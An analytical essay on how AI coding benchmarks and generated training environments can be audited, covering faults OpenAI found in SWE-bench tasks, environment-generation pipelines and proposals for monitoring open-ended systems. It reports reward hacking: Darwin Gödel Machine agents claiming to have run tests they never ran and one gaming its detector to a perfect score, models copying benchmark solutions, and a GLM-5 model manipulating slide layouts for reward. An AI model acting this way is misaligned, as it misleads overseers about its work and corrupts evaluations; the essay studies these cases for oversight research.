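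According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the 500 tasks were still faulty a year and a half later. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

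In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the task described. One bug report describes one error in a mathematical function, but the developers had repaired three errors at once and the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had various faults.

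The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 tasks that a model kept failing and did not check the remaining 362. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16% of the full 500. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept bad ones, because it left out tasks that models passed.

A random sample doesn't have this problem. A day after OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, presented an audit of 100 random tasks from it. The author used Anthropic's Claude to analyze the tests and found many of them too lenient. One task requires the model to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. Another task's tests reject a correct solution. They were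 copied from a program that treated "is not one of" as "is one of", before the program's developers noticed the mistake.

By July 2026 OpenAI had also concluded that SWE-Bench Pro was unreliable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

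| | Agents with a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Agents read the code and ran tests, then a researcher decided | Five engineers reviewed each task |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the benchmark | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with lenient tests as the most common fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. These reviews covered only the tasks flagged by the filter, so they would have missed any faults in the rest.

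Models' pass rates on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the total. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and models may also have found the answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

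### Why the audits count both for and against readability

Readable code made these faults easy to prove, whereas a critic of a Genie 3 world would have no code to quote. Anyone can search for `get_annotation` in the task about type hints and see that it isn't there. One person with a language model was able to publish specific faults in SWE-Bench Pro a day after OpenAI recommended it and about five months before OpenAI changed its mind.

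But three engineers had already reviewed each of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, looking for the same kinds of fault. The later reviewers could use the models' failures to identify suspect tasks, and they could compare the failed attempts with the tests. A reader who has just seen a function called `get_annotation` in the official repair could easily miss that the name is a problem. The problem is much easier to notice when a sensible solution fails because of it.

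Careful reading also takes a lot of labor. The first audit needed at least 828 reviews (six for each of 138 tasks), and the engineers in the second did 1,430. The training pipeline in *GLM-5* builds more than 10,000 environments from the same kind of material, bug reports and fixes in public projects, so reviewing each environment five times would take more than 50,000 reviews.

That pipeline adds requirements to the task descriptions so that a model's solution is consistent with the tests. SWE-Bench Pro does something similar, and the LessWrong audit found that its added requirements often include details the tests never check, so a model could ignore those details and still pass.

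Publishing a benchmark also lets models learn the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the task doesn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release history. A model that has learned the answer can pass a faulty test, which makes the fault harder to notice.

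### Tracing a case of cheating through an archive of agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of agents instead of environments. The archive starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model view and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent picked from the archive studies the logs of its test results and rewrites part of its own program. The system then tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which OpenAI later found many faults.

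The language model's weights never change, so an agent differs from its parent only in its program. The archive records these differences, so a reader can trace them from any agent back to the first. In POET, even a complete record of transfers would only link one set of 2,720 weights to another, and weights are harder to read than programs.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account of the system, reports that its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run. To reduce this, the researchers wrote a function that detected such claims and gave the system the task of improving its score on that function. They report that many of the resulting changes addressed the problem, but some interfered with what the function measured, and one agent got a perfect score this way. The researchers credit the record of code changes with helping them catch this quickly.

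This was a favorable case for reading code because the researchers had already thought of the trick and told the system not to use it, so they knew what to look for. They also had a record of each agent's changes. Sakana AI doesn't report a comparison with reviewers who lacked that record, so it is hard to tell how much the record added to investigating a suspicious score. Foreseeing the loophole wasn't enough to close it, because the researchers had relied on an instruction that some agents didn't follow.

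### How generators test environments made in bulk

Pipelines that write hundreds or thousands of environments rely mainly on automatic tests. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, produced 191 environments in which language models practice using software tools, along with about 7,000 scenarios. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model reads existing collections of tasks and works out what kind of software each task would need.
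2. It plans the data, rules and tools for that software and writes them as a Python class, with about 19 tools on average.
3. A parser discards any file that isn't valid Python.
4. One model calls the tools 100 times without seeing their code. Some calls are deliberately wrong, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. After each call, a second model reads the tool's code, its output and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool worked as expected.
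5. The pipeline discards the environment if fewer than 85% of the calls pass.

The second model in step 4 does much of what a human code reviewer would do. The models that do this testing are smaller versions of the ones that wrote the code.

An environment can meet the 85% threshold and still have serious faults. Suppose it has 19 tools, the calls are spread evenly among them, and the second model never makes a mistake. One tool that never works would cause about 5% of the calls to fail. Two would cause about 11% to fail, and the environment would still pass. A third would lower the expected pass rate to 84%, just below the threshold. A bug that affects one call in 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in the test's 100 calls.

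The reward comes later and is checked differently. For each task, a language model writes a list of conditions and a function to test each one. The reward is the share of conditions that hold at the end, so an agent that meets three out of four earns 0.75. Song and colleagues tested several models on 50 scenarios, and stronger models scored higher, from 37.5 for the weakest to 67.1 for the strongest. This is evidence that the rewards measure some kind of skill. But if one condition were wrong, every model could lose the same points and the ranking would stay the same.

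Song and colleagues describe the threshold and the 191 environments that passed, but their account of the filter omits the number that failed. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) generated text-based games on 100 themes, at an average cost of $4.12 each, and 65 passed all the automatic checks, so the pipeline rejected 35%.

AutoEnv's first check briefly runs an agent in each game and rejects those that crash or hang. The second generates several levels and tests basic properties, such as whether the player can reach the goal. The third has a weaker and a stronger language model play the game and rejects it if the weaker one consistently earns more, since the reward is then probably close to random. This check can't detect a wrong reward that takes skill to earn. If a delivery game mistakenly rewarded picking up parcels instead of delivering them, the stronger model might still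 earn more by picking up more parcels.

The researchers then chose 36 of the 65 games for variety and suitable difficulty. Eight of these have rules that deliberately contradict common sense, such as poison restoring health and water reducing it. A reviewer who found that rule in the code without knowing it was deliberate would probably report it as a bug. AutoEnv writes a separate design file before the code, which would show whether the rule was intended, but a language model writes that file too.

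### Comparing a new version with an old one

Faults are easier to find when a trusted version of the same world already exists. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent rewrite simulators so that they would run faster. For a given seed and sequence of actions, the old version shows what the new one should do at every step. They tested five translations at four levels:

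1. They checked each component separately.
2. They checked that components worked together.
3. They ran 100 complete episodes in both versions with the same seeds and actions, and compared every observation, reward and ending.
4. They trained agents in each version and tested them in both.

The first level, component tests, mattered for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the coding agent could only compare complete episodes, it failed to produce a correct translation after 42 rounds of repairs. It could see that the two robots moved differently but couldn't find the cause. Component tests caught the errors, including a wrong sign in one of the forces, and the translation then succeeded in five rounds. A person reading the code would have had to notice that one sign in about 1,200 lines.

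Training agents in both versions gave less certain results for this robot. Agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the old one. Karten and colleagues count the two versions as equivalent, but the difference of 107 points is slightly larger than their stated margin of 100. The scores also varied by several hundred points between runs, so ten runs aren't strong evidence of a match or a mismatch. Karten and colleagues also note that the versions could still differ in situations that a better agent might reach but none of theirs did.

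This method can't check a world that has no earlier version. For a Pokémon card game, Karten and colleagues turned rules from the web into a Python program and then translated that program into a faster one. If the Python program got a rule wrong, a faithful translation would copy the mistake and pass every comparison.

### Who reads the finished environments

*GLM-5* describes two more ways to check generated tasks, here ones that a model completes by typing commands. In one, a second agent reviews each task against human-written criteria, checking that the software can be built, the tests match the description and there are no obvious shortcuts. In the other, the agent that writes a task also runs the official validation program and revises the task until it passes.

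| System | Environments | Automatic checks | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | 191 | Valid code and 100 tool calls | Designed the pipeline and set the threshold |
| AutoEnv | 65, of which 36 selected | Short run, valid levels and comparison of two models | Chose the final 36 |
| GLM-5's command-line tasks | Thousands | Review by an agent, or a validation program | Wrote the review criteria |
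| Karten and colleagues' translations | 5 | Four levels of comparison with an earlier version | Wrote the instructions and designed the tests |

Karten and colleagues state that people only wrote the instructions and designed the tests, and wrote none of the environment code by hand. One translation alone has 55,000 lines. In the other pipelines too, an environment could pass every check and be admitted without anyone having read its code. Developers may well have read samples while building these systems, though, and the people who chose AutoEnv's 36 games must have known something about the rules.

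People have also found reward errors by watching what agents do. In another GLM-5 environment, a model designs presentation slides as web pages, and part of its reward depends on the measurements of the finished layout. During training, the researchers noticed that the model was cutting off long text and manipulating the spacing to get good measurements, so they changed the program that displays the slides to remove these loopholes. They had designed the reward and knew its rules, but they discovered its faults from the slides.

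### Correct code and the wrong goal

None of these checks would have revealed the problem in CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Its levels would probably pass all three of AutoEnv's tests, because the game runs, the player can reach the coin, and a better player collects it more often. The reward is also correct, since the agent receives it only for collecting the coin.

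Later work has focused on which levels an agent trains on, because the code had no error to correct. The goal an agent learns also depends on the neural network and the training method, which aren't part of the environment program.

A program can at least check for a particular misunderstanding. In the ten-square corridor, it could run the policies "go right" and "go to the coin" from each of the five starting squares and report that they always earn the same reward. After these ten short runs, the developer would know to move the coin. A language model could suggest other policies to compare, but no one could be sure that the list was complete.

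### What no program can decide about every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, also limits what anyone can work out about the environment itself. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A text search can determine whether any program contains the word "door", but no procedure can determine for every program whether the door can ever open.

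A short example shows why this question has no general answer:

```python
def step(state, action):
    t = state["t"] + 1
    return {"t": t, "door_open": has_stopped(Q, t)}
```

Q is another program, and `has_stopped(Q, t)` runs it for t steps and checks whether it has finished. The door opens if and only if Q eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. A procedure that could decide, for every environment, whether its door can open could also decide whether any given Q finishes, so no such procedure can exist.

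The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory. If an episode ends after 1,000 steps and the agent has two possible actions at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 10³⁰¹. Trying them all is possible in principle but not in practice.

The theorem still allows people to answer the question for a particular program. A reader of the earlier locked-door program could tell that the door stays shut. In the corridor, a program can list all ten squares and check which ones the agent can reach. Similarly, a Gödel machine, as originally conceived, rewrites itself only after proving that the particular change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each change instead.

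A more limited language can make these questions easier to answer for a whole class of environments. One example is PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. In basic PDDL, a problem with a fixed set of objects has finitely many possible states, so a program can in principle determine whether the goal is reachable. AutoEnv uses ordinary code instead because it handles continuous quantities and cumulative rewards more easily. Its pipeline has to write a separate program for each game to check whether the game's levels can be solved, and that program may also contain mistakes.

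## Was code chosen to keep training auditable?

AutoEnv chose ordinary code over a planning language that would have been easier to check. POET, OMNI-EPIC, DiCode and AgentGarten faced similar choices, and almost all the reasons given in their papers concern what the agents could learn. Only MirroS makes inspection a requirement, for AgentGarten's worlds, and it does so in order to build more of them.

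The motive for choosing code matters for the next version of a system, because developers tend to keep features they wanted and may drop one they got by accident. It makes no difference to someone who opens a DiCode level today.

### The developers' reasons

Wang and colleagues wanted an algorithm that invents its own curriculum. They argued that the path from present machine learning to human-level intelligence may run through intermediate problems nobody can foresee, so researchers should rely less on intuition to choose them. POET stores a random seed with each course and uses it to rebuild the course whenever it trains or tests an agent there. An auditor can use the same seed. But when the eight numbers ran out of new combinations, the researchers replaced them with small networks that could draw more kinds of terrain and were harder to read.

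OMNI-EPIC continued in this direction. Faldor and colleagues criticize both versions of POET for working within parameters that people had set in advance. They want a system that could generate any possible learning environment, and they chose Python because it is Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle express any computation. Their first version writes code for one physics simulator, PyBullet, and trains a small robot that can drive, turn and jump. They would like a later version to install and modify other simulators, or write new ones.

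OMNI-EPIC mentions interpretability once in its main text. Its archive stores each task as a description and a program, which the paper justifies by the "generality, interpretability, and universality of natural language and programs". Readability was therefore one of three reasons, and the paper doesn't say who would read the archive. In the system itself, the regular reader is a language model, which receives a few similar tasks from the archive before proposing the next one. An appendix adds that the researchers published their code for transparency and reproducibility. This also helps auditors, but the researchers could have published their code even if the system had stored its worlds as numbers.

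OMNI-EPIC's success check is readable for yet another reason. Faldor and colleagues first tried using vision-language models, which can interpret images, to judge from snapshots whether the robot had completed its task. These models weren't accurate enough, so the researchers fell back on having a language model write a function that checks for success. They expect vision-language models to become good enough later.

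Mitsides and colleagues chose code for DiCode because it lets a language model control the starting world, the settings and the goal together, whereas most earlier methods adjusted a few parameters. In EnvGen, an earlier system for a simpler version of the same game, the model fills in a structured configuration file, a format they criticize as less expressive and less flexible than code. That format would probably have been easier to audit, since a program can check each field and reject any value outside a permitted range.

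The researchers' other choices happen to help an auditor. They kept a fixed game engine instead of training a neural world model because an engine guarantees consistent rules, which an auditor can also consult. They used a language model with public weights so that others could repeat the work without a proprietary service. Their impact statement mentions transparent research and the need for continued attention to safety, but it doesn't present readable levels as a means of oversight.

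MirroS comes closest to choosing code for the sake of inspection. In *AgentGarten*, it argues that scaling up environments requires "controllable, inspectable dynamics" as well as varied pictures. This inspection is for the people who build, edit and test the environments. The playbooks are also readable for a practical reason, since each lesson has to be clear enough for "another reader to check it", and that reader is usually an agent in a later round.

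None of these papers gives oversight by someone outside the project as a reason for its choices. That omission is weak evidence about what the researchers thought, because people often discuss a motive in the lab, a talk or an interview and leave it out of the paper. The OMNI-EPIC researchers certainly knew about the safety problem. Jeff Clune, a senior author of both POET and OMNI-EPIC, had co-written *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), and the first paragraph of the OMNI-EPIC paper cites it for risks that researchers must address. The paper doesn't mention those risks again when it argues for writing environments in code.

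### What three safety papers ask for

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a conflict between creativity and control. In most machine learning, a developer states the objective directly, but in an open-ended system the developer sets up incentives and hopes something useful emerges. They compare this role to regulating an economy. They also distinguish what the developer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the agents come to pursue. For example, biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control.

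Reading the code and the rule for choosing environments shows what the algorithm rewards, but not what an agent has come to pursue. The CoinRun agents, for example, ran past the coin they had been rewarded for reaching.

Most of the paper's proposals are experiments. One is to run an open-ended system for a while, then continue several copies of it with different random seeds. If the copies kept producing similar results, developers would have some basis for predicting what the system would do next. Another is to change some physical constants in POET's simulator and see whether its agents still cope, as a cheaper substitute for testing them in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues also want automatic methods for interpreting agents and ways to get more out of limited human input. They suggest studying how a system's encoding affects what it discovers, which is close to the question about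 code, but they don't recommend any particular encoding and write that they have "few confident recommendations" overall.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make human understanding part of the definition of an open-ended system. Suppose an observer has seen the first t things that a system produced and tries to predict number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction. The system is novel to the observer if, for every t and every T after it, there is a later T′ with

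E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system has to produce environments that are both novel and learnable. If a reviewer studies the first 100 environments and then stops, the system will always produce later ones that are harder for that reviewer to predict. A reviewer who keeps reading will predict them better. Even a good audit of an open-ended system therefore goes out of date by definition.

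The definition also implies that a system stops being open-ended for people once its products are too complicated for them to learn from. Hughes and colleagues conclude that people must understand these systems for them to be useful as well as safe. They suggest interpreting the agents, or preferring designs that promote interpretability or teach human observers. An environment program seems to fit this preference better than a stream of frames. However, they don't mention writing environments in code in their safety proposals. They discuss code elsewhere in the paper because language models are good at producing varied programs. A year later, co-author Jack Parker-Holder announced Genie 3 with Shlomi Fruchter, so a general preference for understandable designs is evidently compatible with building worlds without written rules.

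In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the most specific requests. They argue that safety research has to come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They warn that a small change early in a run can cascade, making it hard to reproduce an outcome or find its cause. They want people to monitor what a system generates, filter which products it may build on, and step in when something looks unsafe. Since people can't look at everything, lightweight automatic monitors would screen every product and send worrying ones to more capable reviewers. They also call on policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems.

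A system with an archive already has a place for such a filter. POET never mutates a course that it refused to admit, so a person who could veto courses at admission would also prevent all their descendants. Sheth and colleagues also propose complexity budgets, which limit how much each product may differ from the one before. POET has a similar limit, since one mutation can raise the maximum gap width by only 0.4. A developer could limit the number of lines changed in a program, but that would be a poor measure of the change in the world. In DiCode's level 287, a single requirement to kill eight monsters tripled the rate at which melee monsters appeared.

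Sheth and colleagues don't recommend writing environments in code either. Like the other two groups, they are concerned with everything an open-ended system might produce, including scientific discoveries and new kinds of agents as well as environments.

### How the systems compare

The table applies the five questions from the beginning to each system.

| System | Can a person read the rules? | Can a person read the reward and success check? | Can someone run the same world again? | Is there a record of its origin and why the system admitted it? | Is there a record of which agents trained there? |
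|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Yes, eight numbers and a shared simulator | Yes, one formula for all courses | Yes, from the numbers and seed | Ancestors yes; the paper describes the admission rule in two ways | Only with a log of transfers |
| Enhanced POET | The physics yes; the terrain is clearer as a picture | Yes, the same formula | Yes, if someone saved the network | A family tree of 100 courses; checking novelty takes every agent's weights | One published round of transfers |
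| OMNI-EPIC | Yes, with PyBullet's documentation | Yes, both are generated code | Only with the random draws as well | Related tasks yes; a language model judges whether a task is interesting | Yes, if someone saved each agent's starting point |
| DiCode | Yes, with the game engine | Yes, but the bonus changes with the agent's average | Yes, with the episode's random key | Parents yes; checking a choice takes the success rates at that moment | A single agent, but no published log of replayed levels |
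| Genie 3 with SIMA 2 | No | No, a Gemini model scores videos | Not by an outsider | A prompt; the worlds came from an existing set | Inside Google DeepMind, in a bank of the agent's attempts |
| AgentGarten | Yes | Mostly, in the code and task files | The state yes; the frames need the same renderer and settings | People had the worlds built one at a time | Yes, a fixed model and a list of playbooks |

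Environments usually leave a better record than agents do because the algorithm goes on using them. POET needs the numbers that describe old courses to judge whether a new one is novel. DiCode needs the links between parents and children to choose its next parent level, so Mitsides and colleagues store the levels as a graph. OMNI-EPIC needs old tasks as examples for its language model. The OMNI-EPIC researchers also published the links between tasks, which took little extra work once they had the archive.

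An agent's history has no such use. After POET copies an agent onto a course, it uses the new weights and never has to look up where they came from. In OMNI-EPIC, the agent for a new task starts as a copy of the one that completed the most similar earlier task. Faldor and colleagues describe a run in which task 4 asks the robot to cross a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. The system built the task from two earlier ones, a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, but it copied the agent only from the bridge with moving segments. A person with only the program for task 4 couldn't tell which task the agent came from.

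None of the algorithms needs a person to review its environments, so review is the least regular of all. OMNI-EPIC has no step at which someone approves a task before training. For the paper's evaluation, the researchers asked 50 people to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and 72.7% of the judgments agreed with the generated success checks. The disagreement in the remaining 27.3% suggests that regular review would be useful, although some of it may have been due to the people's mistakes.

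### Whether a by-product can serve as a safeguard

The best argument for relying on readable code is that the code already exists. Faldor and colleagues print one complete generated program, in which the robot must sort 15 pieces of debris into three bins on a construction site and return to its starting place. They included it as an example of the system's output, but readers can also use it to compare the task with its description.

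The robot can't grasp anything, so the code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it. The bins are solid blocks, and a piece counts as placed once it touches the right one, even if it later rolls away. The success check reads the same list of placed pieces that the reward function fills in. Faldor and colleagues value a separate success check because the agent doesn't train on it, which leaves it less open to reward hacking. In this program the two functions are only partly separate, so a mistake about what counts as "placed" affects both. A reader can find this mistake from the printed code alone, though no agent learned from it, because the program comes from a run in which the researchers only simulated the training.

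Missing data is also easier to notice in records that an algorithm uses than in records kept only for auditors. If DiCode lost the links between its levels, it would start choosing the wrong parents, and the developers would have a reason to investigate. A log that nobody opens until an audit could be incomplete for months before anyone noticed.

Developers also have their own reasons to keep environments in code. They need to debug the environments, and a fixed engine keeps the rules consistent. But consistency will be a weaker reason to use code once world models improve, and debugging only requires that the developers themselves can read the code.

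If auditability is only a by-product of using code, nobody has to protect it when it conflicts with another goal. This has already happened in Enhanced POET, which uses networks to generate terrain, and in DiCode, which uses general code instead of a configuration file. DiCode's language model also writes levels while the agent is training, which keeps expensive hardware busy but makes a run harder to repeat.

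Developers have planned or considered some changes that would reduce readability further. If OMNI-EPIC could write its own simulators, a reader might have to study a new physics engine for each task. If a vision-language model took over the success check, a reader could see the model's instructions but would find no success condition in the code. In the instructions they tested, Faldor and colleagues told the model to make an educated guess when unsure, and on the next line to answer that the robot failed when unsure. Someone would have to run the model to find out which instruction it follows.

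AgentGarten could become more or less readable, depending on how its renderer gets more information. The renderer currently receives only the shapes of objects, and MirroS wants to add details such as their colors and how they are spinning. *AgentGarten* suggests structured text or learned numerical features. An auditor could read the text and compare it with the picture, but would have to interpret the features first. MirroS calls both options open problems and doesn't mention this difference.

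Expressiveness, speed and realism are good reasons for these changes, and most of the changes would probably make the systems better at training agents. Readability is therefore a weak safeguard while it remains a by-product. It becomes stronger if a developer requires it, for example by training agents only in worlds with a saved program and a known origin, and lets someone outside the training team enforce the rule.

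### What a deliberate design would add

A developer who wanted auditable training from the start could restrict the language the generator writes in. The language might list the permitted objects, settings and goals, so that a program could check every environment before training. This would rule out some useful worlds. As a compromise, the developer could admit environments in the restricted language automatically and have a person review anything that needs general Python. The rules could also target particular faults. For example, a simple program could reject any success check that reads a variable set by the reward function, which would have stopped the construction-site task.

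Complete logs would include information the algorithm doesn't need. For each environment, they would record the program, the simulator's version, the random seeds, the language model's version and full output, and the scores used to choose its parents. The construction-site program, for example, scatters its debris at random without setting a seed, so the saved program alone wouldn't be enough to restore the same layout. For each agent, the logs would list its environments in order and every copy from one agent to another.

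In a system as small as POET, this would take very little storage. An agent's 2,720 weights take up about 11 kilobytes at four bytes each, so saving the 10,000 or so incoming agents of a long run would take roughly 110 megabytes. Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This seems too strong, since saving the agents would make a run much easier to audit without noticeably slowing it or limiting the courses it could generate.

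A large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so its developers couldn't save a copy at every step. They could save a copy occasionally and record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, more often. An outsider could use the hash to confirm that a saved agent is the one named in the log, but not to rebuild an agent that nobody had saved. Occasionally saving the complete state of a run would also allow the experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, in which several copies continue from the same point.

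Human review slows a system down. DiCode produces a new round of levels about every 26 minutes, and a reader who spends ten minutes on each level would need 70 minutes per round. Reviewing every level before the agent trains on it would take about three people working at all times, or training would have to wait.

Reviewers working in shifts, one at a time, could read two levels per round, or 150 of the run's 530. If they choose levels at random, they have a 28% chance of reading a faulty level when the fault occurs in only one, and about an 81% chance when it occurs in five. If they notice the fault only half the time, their chances of finding it fall to 14% and 53%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find mistakes that a generator repeats, but it will usually miss one that occurs once.

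The reader could also choose some levels because they look unusual. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system should alert people to unexpected and possibly important products. Some of the sample should still be random, because a monitor that selects unusual levels will miss faults that look ordinary. Recordings of the agent's attempts would also help, since many faults are easier to notice in the agent's behavior than in the code.

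Reviewers also need to be able to undo the effects of a bad environment. If someone finds a fault in a DiCode level after the agent has trained on it, the developers can use the links in the archive to find and remove the level and all its descendants. They can then go back to the last of the run's 50 saved agents from before the faulty level appeared. They would lose all the training after that level appeared and at most 40 million steps from before it.

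In POET, the developers would have to find every agent with an ancestor, however distant, that had trained on the faulty course. A short program could list these agents if the developers had kept a log of transfers. Otherwise, they could remove the course but wouldn't know which agents still carried behavior learned on it.
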